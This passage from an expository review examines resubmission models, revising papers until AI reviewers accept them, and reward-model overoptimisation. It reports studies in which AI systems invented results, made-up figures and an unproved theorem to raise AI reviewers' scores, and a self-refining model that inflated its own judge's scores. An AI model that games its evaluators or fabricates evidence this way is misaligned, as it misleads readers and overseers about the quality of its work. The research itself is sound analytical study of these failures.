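The option to keep resubmitting also changes what an acceptance means. In *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) model an author who knows exactly how good a paper is and chooses between a prestigious conference and an outlet that accepts everything. The conference's reviewers assess the paper's quality with random error, and the conference accepts the paper if their assessment clears a stated bar. After a rejection, the author can try again with fresh reviewers at the conference, which can also stand for several equally prestigious ones.

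Let acceptance by the conference be worth *V* and the safe outlet be worth 1. Each round of delay multiplies the value of either by *d*, a number below 1 that is higher for more patient authors. If the paper's chance of acceptance is *p*, trying once and then falling back on the safe outlet is worth *pV* + (1 − *p*)*d*. This is better than taking the safe outlet immediately if

*p > (1 − d) / (V − d)*

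If acceptance is worth three times as much as the safe outlet and each round of delay reduces the payoff by 10%, the author should submit to the conference whenever the chance of acceptance is above 4.8%. The author learns nothing new from a rejection, so they keep submitting until the conference accepts. Every paper with more than a 4.8% chance per round is therefore eventually accepted, and nobody submits the rest. The effective bar is the quality at which the chance is 4.8%. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the effective bar and the stated bar the resubmission gap.

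The table below gives the gap for four kinds of conference and author, assuming reviewers' errors follow a bell curve. For the last column, the errors match the level of disagreement at NeurIPS, each paper has three reviewers, and a quarter of all papers would clear the stated bar on a first submission.

| Value of acceptance (*V*) | Value kept after a round's delay (*d*) | Lowest chance worth trying | Gap, in standard deviations of review error | Share of all papers eventually accepted |
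|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 17% | 0.97 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.8% | 1.67 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1% | 2.29 | 88% |

A prestigious conference can thus reject most submissions in every round and still eventually accept most of the papers that anyone writes. The gap between its stated bar and its effective bar grows with the conference's prestige, the authors' patience and the size of the reviewers' errors. A conference can compensate by setting its stated bar above the quality it wants, but reviewers then have to read and reject many good papers several times. In this model, limiting resubmissions does not change the effective bar, because a paper worth submitting ten times is also worth submitting once, but fewer of the weaker papers get in before their attempts run out.

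Real authors know their papers' quality less precisely, and many give up after a few rejections, so the last column is more an upper range than a forecast. When Zhang and colleagues simulated authors who learn about their papers from the reviews, the trade-off between quality and reviewing work worsened because authors were less able to rule out their own weak papers. Requiring authors to include earlier reviews with a resubmission reduced the reviewing work, sometimes only slightly, without lowering quality.

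The random error in this model includes referees' tastes as well as occasion noise, because each new journal brings different referees and an author can keep submitting until they are sympathetic. In the model, the paper never changes. As in the earlier calculation for repeated attempts, acceptance after many rejections is weak evidence of quality, but real authors may have improved the paper between submissions.

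### How much is repair

None of these studies sorts a representative set of changes into repair and accommodation, so any exact split would be a guess. Bedeian's 25% is the share of authors who made changes they thought wrong, and the share of changes must be much smaller. If each paper went through 30 changes and those authors gave in on three of them, only 2.5% of all changes would be ones the author thought wrong.

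Changes that the author thinks are harmless but unnecessary are probably far more common. An author may add a paragraph on a referee's favorite theory without believing it makes the paper better or worse. The survey's question about incorrect changes would not cover this, but it is still accommodation if other readers see no improvement.

In medicine, much of the measured change seems to repair faults, although the gains are small. In management and sociology, authors mostly rewrite the framing and discussion, and probably more of this rewriting accommodates referees than repairs faults. This judgment is much less certain than the one about medicine, because no outside readers rated the old and new framings in these studies.

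Bedeian cites work by Fiske and Fogg, who concluded that referees seldom contradict each other and mostly make accurate points about different things. Checking whether two referees requested the same change therefore would not settle whether the change improved the manuscript. A better experiment would give copies of one manuscript to two separate sets of referees, have the author revise each copy for its own set, and ask raters who were not involved in either revision to compare both with the original. Changes that these raters also considered improvements would count as repair, even if only one referee had asked for them.

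## Papers revised until AI reviewers accept them

The experiment proposed at the end of the last section would be slow and expensive with human referees but cheap with AI reviewers. They can score hundreds of papers over many rounds, read each version with no memory of the last one, and score unedited copies for comparison. Authors also have increasing reason to write for them. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that the AAAI conference provided AI reviews alongside the human ones in 2026, and that a detection tool classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated.

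### One model as writer and judge

An early test used college application essays. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise 23 student essays five times each. The same model also judged the essays, scoring each version from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggesting improvements. The researchers ran the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. Three human annotators then scored each version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of one essay.

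With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores leveled off and then fell at the last revision. The judge and the humans had given the original essays about the same scores, so the judge was not simply a more generous grader. Of the rubric's four items, only grammar and punctuation had human scores that kept rising along with the judge's. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after one revision or fell. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also higher than the human scores, but by less, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

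A second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge scored the same essays without seeing the conversation between judge and writer, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The model's lasting preferences therefore can't explain the first judge's inflated scores, because both copies had the same preferences. The inflation came from the conversation in the first judge's context, which makes it more like occasion noise, except that it mostly pushed the scores up.

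Pan and colleagues also varied whether the judge and the writer each saw one earlier round of the conversation or three. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores exceeded the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that two copies of a model given the same text come to misread the rubric in the same way. However, each setting had only 23 essays, so even a fairly large gap could fail to reach significance, and the role of shared context is less certain than the gap itself. The result is still a good reason to show a reviewer only the current draft, as most of the later studies did.

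### Resubmitting until the score is high enough

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference that let authors revise and resubmit rejected papers for up to six rounds. It used 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and 100 that an AI system wrote on the same topics. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acted as three reviewers and an area chair. Each reviewer scored the paper before and after a reply from simulated authors, the chair added one more score, and the paper passed if the seven scores averaged at least 6 out of 10. Because the same model gave all seven scores, averaging them reduced random variation but didn't correct for the model's preferences. A related model, DeepSeek-V3, revised the rejected papers in response to the reviews.

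The AI system ran no experiments, because they would have made the simulation too slow. Instead, it predicted results and reported them as findings. A reviewer who knew this would have had to reject all 100 of those papers, but reviewers could not tell from the manuscripts.

| | AI-written papers | Human-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in round 1 | 6.21 | 5.94 |
| Passed in round 1 | 78% | 49% |
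| Average gain from the first revision | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Still rejected after two revisions | None | Some |
| Still rejected after five revisions | None | 5% |

After at most two revisions, every paper with made-up results had passed. (Some of the rejected human papers dropped out after round 1 because the researchers could not get their source files.)

Human readers did not share the AI reviewer's preference for the AI-written papers. Li and colleagues selected the 15 pairs of papers on the same topic in which the AI reviewer had scored the AI-written paper furthest ahead, with averages of 6.5 and 5.68. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing which paper was AI-written. They chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the AI-written one in 10, and called the other 3 ties. This is too few judgments to show that people prefer the human papers, but raters who shared the AI reviewer's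 opinion would have chosen the AI-written paper nearly every time. The human papers were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed their figures and appendices to disguise them.

The AI reviewer's preference was partly for style. When a model polished the wording of 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold.

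The human papers that never passed tended to be about risks, biases and other failings of AI systems. Real ICLR reviewers had given them scores of about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them. Revision hardly changed their scores from AI reviewers. Four AI reviewers, including the one that guided the revisions, scored all six versions, and no reviewer's average changed by more than 0.2 points from the original to the last version. The change was small partly because of how the researchers selected the papers, since any that improved under the guiding reviewer would have passed and left the group.

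### Scores that rise without an edit

Regression to the mean could account for some of the gains in the simulated conference, because only papers with low first scores were revised. Li and colleagues did not re-score unedited papers, but their averages give a rough limit on this effect. The rejected human papers that were revised averaged 5.66 at first and 6.02 after revision, a gain of 0.36. The first average for all human papers was 5.94. If the rejected papers had scored lower purely by bad luck, a second reading without edits would have raised them to about 5.94, so luck can explain at most about 0.27 of their gain. For the AI-written papers, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.42, more than their whole gain of 0.30. An average of seven scores is unlikely to be all luck, so revision probably helped in both cases, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

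*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) included the missing comparison with unedited papers. The study used 984 papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing. Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, reviewed each paper, proposed an edit to answer its own review, and repeated this for ten rounds. In one version, it could make only cosmetic edits, such as clarifying a passage or rearranging it without changing the meaning. The same model also scored the unedited papers ten times.

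| Score after ten rounds, compared with the first score | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Edits under looser instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Edits that could include invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

More than a third of the papers scored higher after cosmetic editing, but 27% scored higher with no changes at all (first row). Cosmetic editing therefore added only 9 percentage points to the share of papers that scored higher, and it reduced the share that scored lower by 6 points. The average effect was small, at 0.2 standard deviations, but with 984 papers it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

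The comparison matters because the reviewer was inconsistent. When Hatzel and colleagues ran it three times on each paper with the same instructions, the scores varied for 79% of papers, and for 20% they differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale. An author who resubmits to such a reviewer until the score goes up, and then stops, will count any increase that happened by chance as a successful revision.

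Rejected papers benefited more from cosmetic edits than accepted papers did. Among rejected papers, 42% scored higher after editing, compared with 26% of the unedited ones. For accepted papers, the figures were 33% and 28%. This may be because rejected papers contain more unclear writing that is easy to fix.

The researchers were surprised that letting the model invent evidence helped no more than cosmetic editing. The model seldom made up better numbers. It mostly added descriptions of further experiments and methods, whether or not anyone had carried them out. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions made the papers inconsistent, which the AI reviewer penalized in the next review, or that the model's safety training held it back from outright fabrication.

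No other model or person scored the edited papers, so it is unclear whether other readers would have seen an improvement. Clearer and better-organized papers may well be better for everyone.

### What a full rewrite changes

Baumann and colleagues tested a more drastic revision. A language model, given a paper and an AI review of it, rewrote the whole text in a single pass for about 25 cents. They tested each of 60 ICLR 2026 papers with 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average on a ten-point scale, and nearly every combination produced a statistically significant gain.

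This result depends less on a comparison with unedited papers than the percentages in the table above do. The researchers chose the papers at random, not for their low scores, so scores that were too high or too low by chance should roughly cancel out in the average. The scores of unedited papers in *Review Arcade* fit this expectation, since 27% rose and 28% fell.

It is less clear what the reviewers were rewarding. Where the text changed, the new versions had 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than the old ones, and 45% more emphatic words, such as "robust". Baumann and colleagues also read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions, but one paper had gained a section of made-up accuracy figures and another a theorem without a proof. The reviewers may therefore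 have given part of the 0.45 increase for evidence that does not exist.

This may explain why *Review Arcade* found so little effect with looser instructions, which its researchers had adapted from the same rewriting experiment. They removed the parts that might encourage substantive changes and had a smaller model make one kind of edit at a time.

Both rewriting models came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's reviewer models tended to raise their scores more than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Baumann and colleagues see this as a sign that models favor text like their own. Claude's scores also rose, so OpenAI models' preference for OpenAI text doesn't explain all of the gain.

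### What AI reviewers have in common

When one AI reviewer guides a revision and another confirms the improvement, the second opinion is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the first. The correlations below are between scores for the same papers.

| Papers | AI with human | Human with human | AI with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 from ICLR 2026 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 984 from ACL Rolling Review | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.26 | Not reported |
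| 100 from ICLR 2025 | 0.50 | Not reported | Not reported |

The first row comes from Baumann and colleagues, who used scores given before authors replied and reviewers conferred. The correlation between human reviewers across all ICLR 2026 papers was 0.18, lower than the estimate of about 0.3 for NeurIPS, possibly because discussion brings scores closer together.

The higher figures for AI reviewers somewhat overstate how well their scores match human ones. In the second row, Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with whichever human score was closest to it. By average error, their best AI reviewer barely beat guessing 2.5 for every paper. In the third row, Li and colleagues used 50 rejected papers with official scores of 4 or less and 50 accepted ones with scores of 6 or more. Leaving out the papers in the middle makes the rest easier to rank.

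AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores, but humans agreed with one another no better. The ceiling described earlier for grant reviewers, the square root of the correlation between people, is 0.37 here. Dividing 0.15 by 0.37 suggests that the AI reviewers' scores would correlate at about 0.4 with the shared human opinion.

If two AI reviewers each had a correlation of 0.4 with the shared human opinion and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The actual correlation was 0.49, so human reviewers did not share about two-thirds of what the AI reviewers agreed on. Doing the calculation separately for the GPT and Claude reviewers lowers that share to about half. Both estimates are rough because there were only 60 papers, but the true share is unlikely to be close to zero.

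The conference's decisions give some reason to doubt that the AI reviewers are agreeing about real merits that people overlook. Among about 8,000 papers with both kinds of review, the average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This isn't a neutral test, since people made the decisions and may have trusted the human reviews more. In any case, a second AI reviewer may confirm improvements that human readers would not see, and adding more AI reviewers to a panel may not solve this.

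### Transfer to a second AI reviewer

Li and colleagues had three other AI reviewers score the AI-written papers that DeepSeek-R1 had rejected, before and after the first revision.

| Reviewer | Original | Revised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (guided the revision) | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

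The held-out reviewers' scores rose by 0.10 on average, about a third of the rise in the guiding reviewer's scores. Some of the difference must be luck, because the researchers picked these papers for their low scores from DeepSeek-R1, not from the other reviewers. The rest presumably reflects preferences particular to DeepSeek-R1. The other three reviewers gave the original versions averages just above the bar of 6, so they found much less wrong with these papers to begin with.

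The estimate of a third is imprecise because there were only 22 papers and the gains were small. It also covers only revisions that could change nothing but the text. Gains from revisions that add real evidence should transfer better.

### Revision with new experiments

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case for revising under an AI reviewer, because its system improves the research as well as the text. The system started with the manuscripts and code of 30 ICLR papers, 25 of which the conference had rejected and five of which it had narrowly accepted. Over five rounds, the system edited the code, ran experiments, added comparisons with other methods and rewrote the manuscript. The original human reviews guided the first round, and an AI reviewer that saw only the current version guided the rest. The process took about nine hours on one graphics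 processor and cost about $65 per paper.

One of the papers was about attacks that make an image model fail whenever a certain patch appears in the picture. The revised version points out that the patch covers a tenth of the image, so it lowers output quality even for a model that nobody has attacked. The patch alone caused 30 percentage points of the 76% total loss, but the paper's usual measure had attributed the entire loss to the attack. Any competent reader would consider this change a correction, regardless of who asked for it.

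The guiding reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each, a gain of 1.16. The average from Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI reviewing service whose comments the system never saw, rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers improved and that the system had not just learned to raise one reviewer's scores.

Picking the best revision makes these gains look larger than they are. Vats and colleagues give the guiding reviewer's score in every round for ten randomly selected papers, and the averages are as follows.

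| Version | Average score, ten papers |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 |
| Revision 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

The best revisions scored 1.3 points higher than the originals, but the final ones scored only 0.5 points higher. Of the 50 score changes from one version to the next, 19 were of two points or more, up or down. One paper scored 6 before revision and 4 after the last round, but comparing the original with the best revision shows no loss because two of the versions in between scored 6.

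The scores for different revisions of one paper had a standard deviation of about one point. If all of this variation were noise, the best-of-n inflation described earlier would raise an unchanged paper's score by a little over a point, about as much as the reported gain of 1.16. Some of the variation must come from real differences between versions, so the inflation was probably smaller. Even so, the gain by itself is weak evidence of improvement.

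The meaning of Stanford Reviewer's 0.65 gain depends on which reviewer's scores were used to pick the best revision. Vats and colleagues say that they used the same best-revision method for both reviewers, which suggests that each gain is based on that reviewer's own highest scores. If so, luck inflates both gains, and dividing one by the other to report that 56% of the gain transfers would be a mistake. However, for two of the ten papers with detailed results, Stanford Reviewer scored the best revision lower than the original, which would be unusual if that score were the highest of five. The 0.65 may instead describe the revisions that the guiding reviewer scored highest, in which case luck in the guiding reviewer's scores would not inflate it. It would then be a fair estimate of the improvement in a second AI reviewer's scores, and about as large as the guiding reviewer's own gain at the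 final revision.

The researchers also had the system revise papers without reviewer comments, using the same general instruction to criticize its own work in every round. These papers' scores rose much less, so the comments helped raise the guiding reviewer's score. They may have done so by identifying real faults or by revealing what this reviewer likes. Scores from Stanford Reviewer for the self-revised papers would have helped distinguish between these explanations, but Vats and colleagues used it only on papers revised with the human and AI reviews.

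The researchers' count of resolved complaints is more informative. The system resolved 128 of 150 complaints about execution (85%), such as missing comparisons, weak evidence and unclear writing. It resolved only 2 of 18 complaints about the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. The second figure is low partly because the researchers told the system to leave a complaint unresolved if fixing it would mean replacing the paper's central contribution.

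The novelty complaints seem to have been justified. Vats and colleagues checked the 17 that remained in the final reviews, across 13 papers. Fourteen cited specific earlier work, and in every case that work existed and supported the objection. Yet all 30 papers scored at least 6 in some round, up from 12 before revision, and in the example the researchers print in full, a 6 came with a recommendation to accept. A paper can evidently reach that score while a sound objection to its main idea remains. This limits how much revision can help rejected papers in general, since about half of the 500 ICLR rejections the researchers sampled involved the idea.

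No human re-scored any of the 30 papers. The new experiments make it likely that people would also see an improvement, more so than for any of the text-only revisions above. But both reviewers that measured the gain were AI systems, and the correlations above suggest that AI reviewers share preferences that people don't have.

### Improvements that people can see

Li and colleagues checked whether revision had fixed what the AI reviewer complained about in 22 of the AI-written papers. They report that 81 of 174 complaints led to an improvement, or 47%, after leaving out 56 that no change to the text could have fixed. (The detailed counts in their appendix add up to 194, which would make it 42%.)

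A reviewer that reads each version afresh will notice different things each time, so a complaint's absence from its second report is not good evidence that the author solved the problem. The AI reviewer's second report no longer mentioned 117 of the original complaints. Two of the researchers compared the relevant passages and agreed that 81 of these had improved. The other 36, about three in ten, had disappeared without a fix that both researchers could see. Some of the 36 may be close calls, because a "no" from either researcher was enough to count a complaint as not improved.

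*APRES* has the best evidence on what people think of whole papers after revision. One AI system searched for a list of criteria that predicted how many citations a paper would get. Another then rewrote papers to score higher on those criteria, with instructions not to change the results. Machine learning researchers and engineers with PhDs, or working towards them, compared the original and revised versions of 364 papers without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair.

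| Raters who preferred the revision | Papers |
|---|---|
| All three | 174 |
| Two | 113 |
| One | 65 |
| None | 12 |

A majority of human readers preferred the revision for 287 papers, or 79%, and revisions won 74% of individual votes. Revision guided only by an AI system's scores can therefore produce text that most human readers like better. The scoring criteria may partly explain this result, because the system had fitted them to the citations of thousands of papers, which reflect the behavior of many readers.

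The raters agreed much less about which papers had improved. Two raters of the same paper made the same choice 67% of the time. Because raters usually preferred the revisions, they would have agreed 62% of the time by chance, so the kappa was only 0.14. They seem to have been responding more to the rewritten style in general than to improvements in particular papers.

The votes do not show how much better the revisions were or whether a conference would have accepted more of them. They are also a poor check on accuracy, because a reader comparing two versions can easily tell which is clearer but not whether a rewritten sentence still describes the experiment correctly. *APRES* barred edits to the tables of results but could not rule out errors in the text. The rewritten papers with made-up figures and an unproved theorem show that this risk is real.

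## Optimising a model against a learned reward

The AI reviewers in the last section guided the revision of single papers over a few rounds. Developers often revise a language model rather than a single text, training it until its writing tends to score well with a reward model. The reward model is trained on a limited number of examples of somebody's preferences, so its scores are at best a good estimate of those preferences.

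Most research on how far developers can optimise a model against such a guess starts from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published in 2022. They wanted to compare a reward model's scores with its labeller's scores on a very large number of answers, which would have cost too much with human labellers. They therefore replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which they called the gold model. It labelled pairs of answers by always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used up to 90,000 of these choices to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model, called the policy, against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

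One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it chose one about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. The gold score recovered when the proxy could choose from even more answers. Scores on single questions are erratic like this, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

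### How far the policy has moved

To compare different amounts of optimisation, researchers measure how much the policy has changed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If the optimised policy gives an answer *x* with probability *P(x)*, and the original policy gave it with probability *Q(x)*, then

*KL = sum over all answers of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))*

The logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become, and KL averages this over the optimised policy's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a KL of 0. If a policy used to answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question half of the time and now does so 90% of the time, the KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats.

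For best-of-n, the KL depends only on the number of answers:

*KL = log n − (n − 1)/n*

Choosing from 16 answers gives 1.8 nats, choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.0. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues optimised the policy with best-of-n and also with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy in many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Let *d* be the square root of the KL. The gold score, in standard deviations above the original policy's average, followed these two formulas:

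*Best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)*

*Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)*

The coefficient α sets how strongly the gold score rises with optimisation, and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off. The researchers estimated both from the data, separately for each method, and the values depend on the proxy.

With β at zero, the best-of-n formula describes only regression to the mean. When the reviewer in the earlier example chose her favourite draft, the held-out rater's gain was about 0.4*d* whether there were 16 drafts or 1,000. The β term adds a loss that grows faster than the gain, so the gold score eventually falls.

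With invented values of 0.6 for α and 0.15 for β, the best-of-n curve peaks when *d* is 2, because its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero at *d* = α/(2β). That corresponds to 4 nats, or the best of about 148 answers. The gain at the peak is α²/(4β), or 0.60.

| Answers to choose from | KL, in nats | Gold gain | Gold gain if β were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
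| 148 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 | 2.40 |

With these values, the first 16 answers give 90% of the maximum gain. The curve is also flat around its peak, so stopping somewhat too early or too late loses little of the gain. A developer who watches only the proxy's score will not notice the peak, because that score keeps rising.

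Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimisation finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe with one method is a poor guide to what is safe with the other. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

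### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many different comparisons clearly improved the results, but going over the same comparisons four times did not.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both policies.

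Developers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts points from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty was no better than stopping early. For a policy that had moved a given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result. They also calculated that, under their assumptions, *k* rounds of collecting fresh labels on the policy's new answers and retraining the proxy would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. This retraining reduces the loss from unusual answers but not the loss from regression to the mean.

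Some training methods adjust the policy directly to fit people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and they have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality rose and then fell as they loosened the limits on how far the policy could move. In the runs with the loosest limits, quality peaked after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a best-of-n type of formula fitted them about as well. The smallest models deteriorated almost at once, while the largest hardly deteriorated under one of the methods.

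*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, were trained to predict its scores on a scale from 0 to 9. As in earlier work, most policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning beforehand ended up with the top score from their own judge, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

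The largest of these judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with the gold judge on ordinary answers, above the conventional standard of 0.80. Good agreement before optimisation evidently gives little protection during it. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that, among models of the same size, accuracy in predicting preferences had no clear relationship with the quality of the resulting policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on imperfect judges, cites a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

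### How much gain the labels can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If a developer has *M* comparisons and lets the policy move by at most *K* nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

*√(the smaller of log M and K)*

Their proof assumes that each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a share *p* of these answers is relevant to any one prompt. They then derive two separate limits on the gain.

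One limit on the reward gain is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A policy chosen without information about the rewards will get the average reward. High rewards are rare, and making rare answers common increases the KL divergence. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, raising the average by *g* standard deviations takes at least *g*²/2 nats, so *K* nats can raise it by at most σ√(2*K*).

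The labels set the other limit, and the lower of the two applies. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a new prompt. The labels give no information about any other answer, so at best the policy can find the highest of 2*pM* draws from a bell curve, which is on average no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this upper limit. The developer picks about √(2*M*) answers and compares every pair, which uses up the *M* comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then takes the highest-ranked answer from a random subset, kept small enough to stay within the KL budget of *K* nats. When the data and the KL budget are both large, the gain from this procedure is within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit.

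The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. If 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt, the limit from 300,000 comparisons is 4.2 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.7.

The KL budget, which determines when to stop, should be about log(*pM*). Moving the model further cannot bring much more gain, because the information in the labels has been used up. In this example the budget is 8 nats, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 8,000 answers. With ten times as many comparisons, it would be equivalent to choosing the best of about 80,000. Because nobody knows *p* for a real set of labels, the formula can help a developer adjust a working limit when the amount of data changes, but it is not much help in finding that limit in the first place.

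The theory does not explain why the gold score falls. It assumes an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected reward given the labels. Optimising harder against such a proxy has diminishing benefits but does no harm on average, so the harm must come from how real proxies differ from the ideal one.

The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of ten dataset sizes between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on new prompts. With the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √*M* and 57% for *M*. The result for log *M*, 99.0%, was too close to distinguish it from √log *M*, but √log *M* fit better with the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of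 the labels.

The result is harder to interpret because every prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement probably came from the added variety, which more comparisons on an old prompt would not provide. The experiment also used no human labels, and it reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

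### When rare errors are very large

Both limits in that proof rely on the bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what happens if extreme errors in the proxy are less rare. They write the proxy's score as true quality plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of large values falls at least exponentially fast, as on a bell curve. It is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly, as with city sizes or stock market losses.

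Suppose the chance of an error above *r* is 1/*r*³. An error of a million then occurs once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that gives such an answer once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy score by 10 without changing true quality. Its KL is only about 0.0003 nats, because KL averages over all answers and nearly all of them are unchanged. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would take at least 50 nats.

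Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors in a learned reward are heavy-tailed, some policies can get an arbitrarily high proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model and no real improvement. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, and a KL penalty cannot rule it out. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that better and better answers exist.

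The condition that errors are unrelated to quality is easy to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, the proxy makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, so however high a score the developer requires, the typical accepted answer is no more than one standard deviation above average in quality.

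To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models' scores for tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would have diverged from the original model by 13 nats and raised its average score by only 0.03. A more powerful search might still find worse errors.

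Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are related, so the features that earn undeserved points also make answers worse. The experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this view, since their policies deteriorated even though the judge gave scores from 0 to 9 and so could not make a huge error.

### The proxy gap and the labeller gap

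All of these gold-model experiments measure how far a proxy's scores depart from those of the labeller it learned from, which can be called the proxy gap. Judging what a reward model's approval indicates about other people's opinions also requires the labeller gap, the difference between the labeller's opinion and other people's.

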